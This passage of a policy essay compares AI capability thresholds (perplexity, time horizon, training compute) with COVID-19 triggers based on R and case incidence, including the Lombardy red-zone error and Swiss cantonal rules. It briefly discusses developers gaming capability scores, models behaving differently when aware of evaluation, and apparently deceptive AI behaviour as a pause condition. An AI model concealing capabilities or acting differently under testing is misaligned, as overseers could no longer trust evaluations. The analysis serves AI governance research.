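# Using a single capability number to trigger AI policy, judged against the COVID-19 record

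## What a policy trigger is and why governments want one

A policy trigger is a rule that sets off an action when a measured number crosses a line. Governments used such rules throughout the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2021 the German parliament amended the Infection Protection Act to impose a night-time curfew and other restrictions on any district whose seven-day count of newly reported infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 residents on three consecutive days. Similar proposals have since appeared for artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, asked AI developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

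A policy trigger has three parts, which are a metric, a threshold, and an action to take when the metric crosses the threshold. The German rule specified all three. So far, the OpenAI proposal has only a metric (perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text) and a rough condition for going further. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman did not state where the first limit should sit, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. Readers can easily miss these gaps because a well-defined metric makes the proposal look precise.

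A number can enter a decision in three ways, and people who argue about triggers often have different ones in mind. Officials can consider it alongside everything else and remain free to do nothing. It can prompt a review, where crossing a threshold obliges someone to look more closely but leaves the outcome open. Or it can settle the decision automatically, as under the German curfew rule, which left local officials no judgement to make once the count was known.

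How a number should be used depends on how closely it tracks the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using the amount of computation behind a model only as an initial filter to pick out models for scrutiny, because it is easy to measure and forecast but tracks danger poorly. Tests of what a model can do track danger better and could be the main trigger for extra safety measures. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis in theory, but for AI they are so unreliable that the paper recommends letting them inform decisions without determining them. Some older industries combine these uses. In the British nuclear industry, the paper notes, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant counts as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. When the risk falls between those limits,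 people have to argue whether it is acceptable.

Experts tend to agree. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presented 98 statements to 166 specialists in autumn 2024. Respondents generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, and that outsiders should be able to verify them and governments to enforce them. They disagreed about the role of training compute, but widely agreed that it should not be used alone to determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. The survey is weaker evidence on whether triggers are a good idea, because it had no direct question on this. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, though some participants still questioned whether they are.

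### Five numbers

Two of the metrics in this comparison come from epidemiology and three from AI.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people infected by one infected person at a given time. If R is 1.2, a hundred infected people infect 120 others, who infect 144 more. If R is 0.8, they infect 80, who infect 64. Epidemiologists infer R from data that arrive late, because they can't observe it directly.

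Incidence is the number of new confirmed cases per 100,000 people over a set period, usually seven days. Calculating it requires only test results and a population figure, which made it practical for district-level rules, but it rises and falls with the amount of testing.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR's statistical model predicts that an AI system will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. At that probability, a four-hour time horizon means the system has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert four hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI system itself runs.

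Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act already presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and it places stricter duties on their developers, who may contest the presumption.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues for using pretraining loss as a shared yardstick, on the ground that most of what developers do with a model harnesses intelligence gained by learning to predict a very large body of text.

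### The case for deciding in advance

The simplest argument for a policy trigger is speed. If infections double every week, a government that debates for three weeks faces an epidemic eight times as large as when the debate began. With a rule already in place, it can act without that delay. In AI, the safeguards are usually what takes time. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that protections against chemical, biological or advanced cyber threats may take significant resources and time to build, and that they need to be in place before a model's release. If a threshold is announced early, developers can see what they will need and roughly when.

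Predictability matters as much to those who must follow a rule as to those who write it. A shop owner in a German district could check the local COVID-19 incidence each morning and guess whether the shop would open normally the following week. An AI developer that expects its models to reach a threshold in two years can hire security staff now. The Frontier Model Forum adds that without thresholds, decisions about safety measures tend to become ad hoc, with no settled way to weigh benefits against risks. The Forum represents companies that would have to follow such rules and have an obvious interest in knowing them beforehand, but that doesn't make its point wrong.

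The argument from commitment is that governments should set a trigger before a number comes in high, because by then acting places an immediate burden on people who will complain, while its benefit is a harm that never happens. Koessler and colleagues expect that limits fixed beforehand would help ensure that people act on risk estimates, and would restrain motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines the conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that shows apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met them, so developers should pause now. The conditions were picked with hindsight, so they are poor evidence of what anybody would have signed in 2020, but the post does show how a standard can drift when nobody has written it down.

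Committing to a threshold in advance gives some protection against lobbying. Companies can still lobby over the threshold, but if they must do it years earlier, they may not know which side of it they will be on. This protection worked better for districts in an epidemic than it is likely to work for AI, because only a handful of developers build the most capable models, and each can forecast its own next model fairly well.

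In the AI policy literature, promises of this kind are called if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives their form: if a model turns out to be capable of X, its developer must have mitigations Y ready, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published such a framework, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to. A group of prominent researchers later called for a blueprint that maps possible conditions to candidate policy responses, and the news outlet Transformer noted the resemblance to if-then commitments. Much of the appeal of these commitments is political, because people who think a dangerous capability is imminent can sign the same one as people who think it will never arrive, who expect it to require little more than some testing. Karnofsky,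 who helped develop the idea, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The "if" in these commitments is a description in words, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. His example is a model whose advice would give a malicious person with no specialist background, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. No one can run that experiment. Evaluators could instead ask volunteers to carry out harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help, but this is slow and expensive. More often they give the model a set of questions about biology or chemistry, which is cheaper but further from the actual harm. A model that fails easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show that it is close.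 Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that mitigations fall due when tests suggest the capability is near, before there is proof that it has arrived.

What makes a tripwire worth having? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria:

- A plausible threat model connects the capability to harm beyond the risks that society already faces.
- Cutting the risk to a low level could require difficult mitigations. If the fix is cheap, developers can simply apply it now.
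- The potential damage is very high. He looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests of the capability that anyone could practically run.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

A threshold on a single general number has trouble meeting the first criterion. Pretraining loss and time horizon are not tied to any particular threat, so a threshold on either is meaningful only once someone has shown which dangerous capability tends to arrive at which value. The criterion was easier to meet with the COVID metrics because every infection was itself an instance of what governments were trying to prevent.

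Karnofsky warns that many of the tests in use in 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and thinks voluntary promises will not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He also thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may suit a watch-and-respond approach better than a precommitment. Early commitments can include an escape clause that releases a developer if a rival outside the scheme is about to overtake it. Such a clause may be necessary to get anyone to sign, but it means the commitment could lapse when competition is fiercest.

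### What pressure does to a number

All of this assumes that the metric keeps measuring what it measured when the threshold was set. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave the standard reason for doubt in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him, a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Goodhart was thinking of the relationship between the money supply and other economic quantities, which looked stable until officials tried to use it to guide policy. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later and is broader.

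The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more a quantitative social indicator is used for decisions, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more it tends to distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was school achievement tests, which are useful while teachers aim at general competence but lose their value once teachers aim at the scores. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the activity being measured, in this case teaching, as well as to the measure.

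Neither law specifies how a given number will fail. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms of failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the proxy also selects on noise. Among several hundred districts, some that cross an incidence threshold in a given week will have had a chance cluster of cases. Suppose a test score is the sum of true ability and luck, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A model that scores 20 points above average then has an expected ability only 10 points above average, because half of the variation in scores is luck. *Embedded Agency* describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since a statistician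 who knows the distribution of the noise can correct for it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy moves outside the range where people have observed its correlation with the target. The link between pretraining loss and useful ability comes from past models, so setting a loss threshold for future models means extrapolating from them. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but writes that he does not know what those capabilities will be.

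Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on a proxy does not affect the goal. For example, a health office that halves its testing lowers recorded incidence without preventing any infections.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with their own goals games the proxy. Replying to David Manheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily worsen its perplexity score while barely hurting the capabilities it cares about. Manheim, who co-wrote the four-variant paper, thought pretraining perplexity was harder to game than most plausible metrics, but agreed that sabotaging the score on a given dataset would be trivial.

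In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and in particular on how often that gap is very large. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. The law is more likely to hold when the gap has a long-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme discrepancies are not especially rare, and optimisation can then be counterproductive. This risk is hard to assess in AI policy because estimating the tail of a distribution takes many observations, and there have been few frontier models.

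A trigger also puts the most pressure on developers near the threshold. A developer just below it may gain a great deal by understating its score, while one far below gains nothing. This pressure is unusual because developers ordinarily want their models to look as capable as possible. Under a capability trigger, the same company still wants to market its model as strong but also wants to report a low score.

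### Where epidemics and AI differ

Health authorities missed many COVID-19 infections, but the infections existed whether or not anyone tested for them. Hospital admissions and deaths offered a separate check, and a sufficiently careful random survey could estimate how many people had the virus in a given week. Testers have to elicit an AI capability before they can measure it. Karnofsky explains that a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability may show it after different prompting, further training or access to better tools, so a low score may reflect inadequate testing. A model that has memorised similar tasks can also look more able than it is. Karnofsky doubts that any test will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability.

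Governments had political reasons to prefer low COVID-19 case counts, but AI developers have a commercial stake in the measurement, because they own the product being tested and lose money if it crosses the threshold. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay under a threshold. AI models, unlike viruses, may also behave differently because they are being tested. Pachocki, in a passage that Manheim quotes, expects models' awareness of being evaluated to increase further.

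An R of 1 marks the arithmetic boundary between growth and decline, but no AI metric has a comparable point. Regulators also can't base an AI threshold on experience, as they did in aviation. American aviation guidance limits catastrophic failure conditions to one in a billion per flight-hour. The Frontier Model Forum attributes aviation's success with such limits to empirical data and well-understood ways of failing, both of which frontier AI lacks. For these reasons, the COVID record is better evidence of how officials and regulated parties behave around a threshold than of where to set one for AI.

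Mistakes in AI policy are also harder to reverse. During the pandemic, German districts went in and out of restrictions as their incidence rose and fell, and a government that had set a bad threshold in spring could change it by autumn. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies, whatever a later measurement shows.

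## Reading the reproduction number R

In *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2020) attribute the popularity of R to its simplicity, since people can tell from a single number whether transmission is rising or falling. But unless investigators trace every infection to its source, they have to estimate R with a statistical model, and their modelling choices can move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

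### From case reports to an estimate

Most methods compare today's new infections with the earlier infections that could have caused them. In the notation of Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different*, the estimate is roughly

R = X(t) / [w(1)·X(t−1) + w(2)·X(t−2) + w(3)·X(t−3) + …]

where X(t) is the number of people infected on day t. The weight w(i) is the probability that i days pass between one person's infection and the infection of someone they pass the virus to. Epidemiologists call this gap the generation time.

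Suppose the generation time is four days for a quarter of transmissions, five days for half and six days for the remaining quarter. Suppose 102 people caught the virus four days ago, 100 five days ago and 98 six days ago. The bottom of the fraction is then 0.25 × 102 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 98, which is 100. If 110 people catch the virus today, R is 1.1.

In practice, nobody knows how many people caught the virus today. Health offices receive reports of positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths, which all come later than the infections that caused them. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* (Huisman, Scire and colleagues, 2022) describes how the ETH Zurich group that produced Switzerland's official estimates worked backwards from these reports. The group first smoothed the daily counts to remove weekly patterns, such as the drop in testing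 at weekends. They then used the known distribution of delays between infection and report to estimate how many people had caught the virus on each past day. Finally, they applied a version of the fraction above to these estimates, averaging over three days. They did this separately for cases, admissions and deaths, so that a distortion in one source would show up as a disagreement with the others.

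Each data source has a weakness. Case counts can miss many infections without biasing the estimate of R, as long as the share detected stays the same, because the undercount affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally. But if testing finds 25% of infections in one generation and 30% in the next, R comes out at 1.2 when the true value is 1. Death counts depend less on testing, but deaths come so late that an estimate based on them may describe transmission a month ago. Estimates based on hospital admissions may be distorted if hospitals change whom they admit as they fill up.

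Estimates of R also depend on the assumed generation time. Brockhaus and colleagues compared eight research teams that regularly published R for Germany and found that their assumed average generation times ranged from 3.6 to 10.3 days. In the example above, infections grow by about 1.9% a day, which implies an R of about 1.07 with a fixed generation time of 3.6 days and about 1.2 with one of 10.3 days. A longer assumed generation time moves R further from 1, whether R is above or below 1. This does not by itself turn growth into decline, but it could easily move an estimate across a threshold of 1.1 or 0.9.

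Brockhaus and colleagues also recalculated the estimates after standardising these choices one by one, and concluded that data source, generation time, delays and smoothing can matter at least as much as the statistical method. The teams often disagreed in their published estimates for the first half of 2021 about whether R in the same country had been above or below 1 on a given day. All of these estimates were downloaded that July, when the data had had weeks to settle.

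### From R to doubling time

R counts infections per generation, while hospitals and ministers work in days. To convert one to the other, suppose every generation takes T days. Infections then multiply by R every T days, and the time they take to double is approximately

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a generation time of five days, infections double in about 36 days at an R of 1.1 and in about 13 days at 1.3. At an R of 2 they double every five days. The same formula gives halving times when R is below 1, so infections halve in about 33 days at an R of 0.9 and in about a week at 0.6.

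Small differences in R near 1 therefore matter more than they appear to on a dashboard. A government that learns R is between 1.1 and 1.3 may have five weeks before infections double, or less than two. Even at an R of 0.9, when the epidemic is shrinking, a hospital that is already full would wait a month for new infections to fall by half.

### What R leaves out

R doesn't measure how many people have the virus. It equals 1 whether 100 people catch the virus each day and infect another 100, or 50,000 do and infect another 50,000. The second epidemic could overwhelm hospitals that the first might barely affect.

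Germany faced this problem in December 2020. Covid-Simulator (2020), a German forecasting project, put the national R at 0.95 early that month and calculated that, if it stayed there, the country would still have about 14,000 new cases a day at Christmas. A week later the outlook was worse. The project calculated that even if R fell from 14 December to 0.6, about its level in the first lockdown, incidence at Christmas would still be above 100 per 100,000 and the peak load on intensive care in December would hardly change. A trigger that lifted restrictions whenever R fell below 1 would have lifted them under both forecasts.

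A high R can also overstate the danger. People in New Zealand and Taiwan mixed fairly freely for much of the pandemic, which might have supported an R of around 3 had the virus been circulating, but this hardly mattered with almost nobody infected. The AI metrics in this comparison have the opposite limitation, because a time horizon or a pretraining loss is a level, and a single reading doesn't show how fast it is changing.

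R also becomes unreliable when cases are few or clustered. In June 2020 an outbreak at a meat-processing plant in the district of Gütersloh infected more than a thousand workers. Germany as a whole had only several hundred new cases a day, and the national R published by the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, rose above 2 for a few days. In a country with 400 cases a day, another 400 from one factory would double the numerator of R. The rise was real, but most of it came from one workforce, so it was almost no guide to the risk in Hamburg or Munich. Vegvari and colleagues advise treating such an epidemic as a set of separate local outbreaks, and looking at cases per head, admissions and spare intensive-care beds alongside R.

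Averaging R across regions can hide growth as well as exaggerate it. Suppose there is no travel between two regions, and 1,000 people have the virus in the first, where R is 0.9, while 100 have it in the second, where R is 2. The next generation has 900 infections in the first region and 200 in the second. The total is still 1,100, so national R is exactly 1. The total then rises to 1,210 and, a generation later, to 1,529, by which time the second region has more infections than the first. Looking at each region separately would have revealed the growth from the start. For this reason, *Distributed Reproduction Numbers of Networked Epidemics* (2023) proposes giving each community in a network its own reproduction number, and shows in simulations that these local numbers reveal trends within and between communities that a single network-wide number cannot.

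Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026) argue in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* that this problem is common. Because R usually averages over different groups, an estimate of 1 can conceal early signs of a resurgence, and complex changes among the groups can be mistaken for noise. They call this a false positive for stability. A trigger meant to impose restrictions when R rises above 1 would then miss the crossing and not impose them, even though the danger is present.

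An obvious remedy is to track the fastest-growing part of the epidemic, but Parag and colleagues find that this overcorrects. Epidemiologists can arrange the groups' reproduction numbers in a table, called a next-generation matrix, that records how many infections each group causes in itself and in every other group. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the rate at which the whole system would eventually grow. In the two-region example it is 2 from the beginning. In a small group, however, three infected people may infect six others by chance, and the eigenvalue amplifies such accidents, so a trigger based on it would produce false alarms.

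They propose using a statistic called E, which they adapt from earlier work and derive from R using the theory of experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies how to get the most information from limited data. They find that E = 1 is compatible with a much narrower range of situations than R = 1, nearly all of them stable, and that E is still robust to noise. This makes E a better candidate for a threshold. However, it requires infection counts for each group, and a health ministry would have to decide which groups to use.

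R also doesn't show superspreading. If 100 people each infect one other person, R is 1. If ten of them infect ten people each and the other 90 infect nobody, R is still 1. In the second case, a traveller who brings the virus into a town has a 90% chance of infecting nobody and a 10% chance of starting a cluster of ten. A limit on large indoor gatherings might prevent most transmission in the second case but would do much less in the first, and a government that knows only R cannot tell which case it faces.

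### Delay, revision and the on/off switch

An R published today describes transmission some time ago. In a situation report (*Lagebericht*) from early November 2020, the Swiss government's scientific task force said that trends in confirmed cases reflected infections from eight days earlier on average. The delay was ten days for hospital admissions, 12 for intensive-care beds and 17 for deaths. With data up to 5 November, the task force could calculate R only up to 26 October, when it was 1.19 (uncertainty range 1.10 to 1.34).

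Italy's published figure relied on even older data. The weekly bulletin of 12 February 2021 gave Lombardy an R of 0.97, but LegnanoNews (2021) reported that the data ended on 27 January, so the figure reflected transmission under January's restrictions. If R is 2 and the generation time is five days, infections quadruple in ten days. A trigger based on R therefore falls furthest behind the epidemic when a fast response is most important.

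The latest figures are also the most likely to change. In the worked example, if 15 of today's 110 infections reach the database late, the first estimate of R is 0.95, and it rises to 1.1 once the missing reports arrive. Brockhaus and colleagues measured how often this happened in Germany between October 2020 and July 2021 by comparing each estimate with the same team's estimate for the same date, made 70 days later. For two of the eight teams, more than a third of the most recent estimates ended up on the other side of 1. These reversals roughly halved when the researchers counted only those that crossed the whole band from 0.97 to 1.03, so many were small changes in a number that had been close to 1 all along, though a rule with a threshold at exactly 1.00 would still have treated them as reversals.

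A 95% uncertainty interval for R should contain the settled estimate about 95% of the time. One team's intervals contained it only about a quarter of the time. Another team's always contained it, but they were so wide that they almost always included 1, so they could seldom establish whether the epidemic was growing.

A stable estimate can also be inaccurate. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research rarely had to revise its figures, because it fitted its model to ten days of data and then averaged the results over another seven. On 27 October 2020, the day before German leaders agreed on a partial national lockdown, the Bavarian premier Markus Söder cited the centre's R of 0.57 for his state. Members of the opposition called for looser restrictions. The Robert Koch Institute's figure for Bavaria that day was 0.9. The state's health office later said it followed both sources and did not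 always state which one it was quoting. If the generation time were five days, infections would halve in about six days at an R of 0.57 and in about 33 days at 0.9.

These problems make R a poor on/off switch for restrictions. Anyone deciding whether to reopen restaurants needs to know how likely a diner is to sit near an infected person, which depends on how many people have the virus now. R does not measure that, and it lags even as a guide to growth. British ministers recognised this at the outset. In his address of 10 May 2020, Boris Johnson said the country's alert level would depend primarily on R "and the number of coronavirus cases". The public message often left out case numbers, though, and many people remember only R.

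Delay also distorted arguments about whether lockdowns had been necessary. Critics claimed that the strictest measures had been pointless, citing estimates that R had fallen below 1 before those measures began. Huisman and colleagues found that in spring 2020 R was significantly above 1 before the lockdown in 15 of the 19 European countries that imposed one. Germany was an exception, but its result depended heavily on whether they used symptom onset dates or case report dates. They also warn that smoothing spreads a sudden fall over neighbouring days. In countries where estimated R fell below 1 within a few days of the lockdown, such as Austria and Switzerland, they could not rule out that the true value had fallen below 1 before the lockdown.

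### Lombardy's week in the red zone

In November 2020 Italy began sorting its regions into coloured zones, using R as one of several inputs. Red zones had the tightest restrictions. Every Wednesday each region sent its data to the Istituto Superiore di Sanità (ISS), the national health institute. The ISS calculated the indicators and returned them to the regions, which could point out errors. A national monitoring committee discussed the results on Friday, and the health minister then signed an order setting the colours.

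On 15 January 2021 the committee had an R estimate of 1.4 for Lombardy, Italy's most populous region, with a narrow interval of 1.38 to 1.43. That estimate and a high overall risk rating put the region in the red zone. The regional government sent a written objection comparing its figures with those of other regions, some of which appear below (Regione Lombardia, 2021).

| Region | New cases per 100,000, 4–10 January | R on 30 December | Overall risk |
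|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | 133 | 1.40 | High |
| Lazio | 179 | 1.10 | High |
| Emilia-Romagna | 285 | 1.15 | High |
| Bolzano | 321 | 1.50 | High |
| Veneto | 366 | 0.96 | Moderate |

Lombardy had little more than a third of Veneto's incidence and was below the national average of 183, yet it faced tighter restrictions. The region also objected that the R value was out of date. It described 30 December, and since then weekly cases had stopped rising and dipped by 1.8%. The region disputed the number of hospital beds as well. The calculation used about 1,200 intensive-care places, but the region argued that it could open more than 1,800 and would then not exceed the 30% occupancy threshold.

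These criticisms of R as a trigger were reasonable, but Lombardy's officials missed the actual mistake. They had every reason to look for an error in the number, yet they accepted 1.4 as plausibly explained by the rise in cases over Christmas, from 10,920 in one week to 13,721 in the next.

The error came from two fields in the case database, the date of first symptoms and the "clinical status", which ranged from very mild to severe. Italy used these fields to identify people with symptoms, the only cases it included when calculating R. According to the Istituto Superiore di Sanità's *Lombardia, l’algoritmo è corretto e funziona in modo uguale* (2021), if a record had a date but no clinical status, the system provisionally counted the person as symptomatic. If the status was still blank when the person recovered or died, the system reclassified the case as asymptomatic and removed it from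 the calculation.

Lombardy had enough of these records to matter. Older cases with a blank status dropped out of the count as people recovered, while recent ones stayed in. Suppose that 100 people really developed symptoms in each of two successive weeks, and that each week's records also included 100 people with a date but no status. Once the older group had recovered, the database would show 100 symptomatic cases in the first week and 200 in the second, so the epidemic would appear to have doubled when the true number of new symptomatic cases had stayed the same.

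On 20 January Lombardy sent a corrected database. The number of people whose symptoms had begun between 15 and 30 December fell from 14,180 to 4,918, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Lombardia rossa per errore*, and average R fell from 1.4 to 0.88. The overall risk rating remained high, but VareseNews' *Il documento dell’ISS che attribuisce alla Regione l’errore sulla zona rossa* (2021) reports that the region's transmission now matched the mildest official scenario. The minister moved Lombardy to orange after one week in red, although the red zone was meant to last at least two, as SaronnoNews' *Nel monitoraggio settimanale l’Rt lombardo scendo sotto la soglia di 1* (2021) notes. By then the region had gone to court over the red zone, and shopkeepers had lost a week of the January sales.

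Lombardy and the national authorities blamed each other. Attilio Fontana, the region's president, said that Lombardy's data had been correct and that it had never amended them, VareseNews (2021) reported. He blamed an anomaly in the algorithm and said technicians at the Istituto Superiore di Sanità had asked for additional information, not a correction. The institute replied that the algorithm had not changed since April, that every region used the same one, and that Lombardy had never contested its estimates. The health minister, Roberto Speranza, wrote in the order ending the red zone that he was acting on data "rectified" by the region, a word Fontana rejected, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Regional governors from the League, Fontana's party, demanded an immediate review of the procedures.

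Emails between the institute and Lombardy support the institute's account of where the error began. The institute's technicians asked Lombardy to check its data on 7 January, more than a week before the red zone began, and Blitz Quotidiano reports that the region did not answer until 19 January. Lombardy then asked the institute to recalculate R to reflect changes in how the region counted recovered and deceased patients. On 22 January the head of Lombardy's welfare department asked the institute to re-evaluate R for the earlier week.

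The region's complaint about the algorithm still has some merit. The formula worked as designed, but the design made missing data look like growth, and the institute knew that Lombardy had unusually many blank fields. It had flagged the anomaly several times but kept publishing an R with an interval only 0.05 wide. That interval accounted for statistical noise in the 14,180 cases but not for the possibility that most of them should have been excluded. The institute also assumed that a region agreed with the weekly figures if it didn't object, which is a weak check when the region's own staff have missed the problem. An AI rule that relied on developers' test results would need to settle the same questions in advance, including what to assume when a field is blank and whether a known anomaly suspends the trigger.

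### The Swiss cantonal rule

Switzerland gave R a more decisive role than Italy did. In early December 2020 the Federal Council, the national government, urged cantons whose R was 1 or higher to tighten their measures. zug4you's *New Corona measures of the Federal Council* (2020) listed eight such cantons. Zug's R was 0.91. A week later the government included R in a law.

From 12 December, restaurants, shops and leisure facilities across Switzerland had to close at 7 p.m. A canton could extend this to 11 p.m. if its R had been below 1 and its incidence below the Swiss average for at least seven days, and if it had enough capacity for contact tracing and health care. The Swiss Federal Council's *Coronavirus* (2020), which announced the rule, records that a large majority of cantons disagreed with the government's action. In *Wenig überzeugende neue Corona-Massnahmen des Bundes*, the main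 business federation, economiesuisse, called the new measures only partly convincing but welcomed the government's decision to finally use objective criteria.

Six western cantons qualified at once: Geneva, Vaud, Fribourg, Neuchâtel, Jura and Valais, as The Local's *Swiss authorities announce new coronavirus rules* (2020) reported. They had reduced infections with their own measures in November and had jointly asked for an exemption. Valais used only part of its freedom, letting restaurants and shops stay open until 10 p.m., and planned to return to the national closing time if infections rose by 25%, according to the local broadcaster rro (2020).

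The design was careful in some respects. The second condition supplied some of the information about infection levels that R lacks. A canton needed seven good days to relax its rules but lost the right after three consecutive days with R above 1, so a single bad estimate could not close its restaurants. Officials had to check the figures daily. The government also specified whose estimate counted, which would have prevented the confusion in Bavaria.

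The rule's weaknesses were in its numbers. The incidence condition was relative, so in a national surge a canton could stay below average while its own cases climbed. The R values were about ten days old. The Swiss Federal Department of Home Affairs' *Covid-19-Verordnung besondere Lage* (2020), the official notes on the rule, acknowledged this delay but described the values as a good indicator of current infections. By the time three values above 1 had appeared, transmission would have been growing for about 12 days, almost long enough for infections to double at an R of 1.3.

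On 18 December the government ordered restaurants and many leisure facilities to close nationwide from the 22nd, but let cantons that met the conditions reopen them. The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Massnahmen in der besonderen Lage zur Bekämpfung der Covid-19-Epidemie* (2020) set the limit for R at 1.00 and lowered it to 0.90 from 5 January. Whether a restaurant could open at all now depended on R, whereas a week earlier only its closing time had.

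The estimates were not precise enough to justify two decimal places. Huisman and colleagues, who produced them, report that the estimate for a given day changed as later data arrived, and sometimes overshot or undershot its settled value when transmission was changing quickly. In their simulations, the last few estimates could fall outside the interval that later data supported, especially when R was rising, which is when a canton most needed to reverse course. Because the cantonal figures directly affected policy, the group left the four most recent estimates for each canton off its dashboard, which made the published figures steadier but older. Using more detailed Swiss records on reporting delays usually changed the national estimate only slightly, but on some days it changed by as much as 20%, twice the distance between the two legal limits. Chance variation was an additional problem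 in small cantons such as Jura, which had about 73,000 residents.

The law applied the limit to the published R without accounting for its uncertainty. The published intervals were also too narrow. The ETH group widened them on 26 January 2021 to include more sources of error. Brockhaus and colleagues found that the group's 95% intervals for Germany contained the settled value considerably more often after the change.

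By then the rule had ended. On 30 December the government had decided against further tightening because its criteria were not met. The Local's *Switzerland rejects further coronavirus lockdown despite worrying situation* (2020) reported that R was then below 1, infections and admissions remained high, and two new variants had appeared in the country. A week later the Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Massnahmen in der besonderen Lage zur Bekämpfung der Covid-19-Epidemie* (2021) abolished the cantonal exemptions with effect from 9 January. The rule had lasted four weeks, and the limit of 0.90 had applied for four days.

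### What R was good for

R did help the public understand exponential growth, which raw case counts do not convey easily. In December 2020 the Swiss government explained that 100 infected people were on average infecting more than 100 others, so cases were again growing exponentially (Medical Xpress, 2020). Almost anyone can follow that explanation, but few people can see exponential growth in a week of case numbers. R also indicates how much transmission must fall for infections to stop growing. If R is 1.3, contacts or the chance of infection per contact must fall by at least 23%, because 1 divided by 1.3 is about 0.77.

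The estimates were good enough for this purpose when the virus was widespread and analysts took the uncertainty seriously. Huisman and colleagues tested their method on simulated epidemics in which they knew the true R. In their main scenario, which resembled the course of 2020 in many European countries, the method never put R significantly above 1 when it was really below. It put R significantly below 1 when it was really above in some simulations, but only at two points in time, when the true value was slightly above 1. An estimate was significantly above or below 1 if its whole uncertainty interval was. A trigger built on that test would have three possible outcomes (growing, shrinking and too close to tell), and its designers would have to decide beforehand what to do about the last.

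Britain came closer to this in how it published R, though not always in how politicians talked about it. The government's modelling advisers combined estimates from several academic groups and released a range each week. A range of 0.9 to 1.1, for example, showed that the modellers did not know whether infections were rising or falling. From the summer of 2020 the advisers also published the daily growth rate, which can be estimated directly from the trend in cases or admissions, without assuming a generation time, and which makes the speed of an epidemic easier to see.

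## Keeping a trigger tied to the harm: COVID case thresholds

Germany based its main COVID-19 rules on case counts instead of R. *Geeignete Maßzahlen für ein Pandemie-Management*, published in May 2020 by the Zi, a research institute for outpatient care, recommended a threshold for weekly new infections, partly because R is unreliable when cases are few.

For about a year, the case count was a reasonable guide to the harm German leaders wanted to prevent. Vaccination then changed how much illness a given number of cases caused, and the government took until autumn 2021 to replace the metric.

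### Ten cases a week for each tracing team

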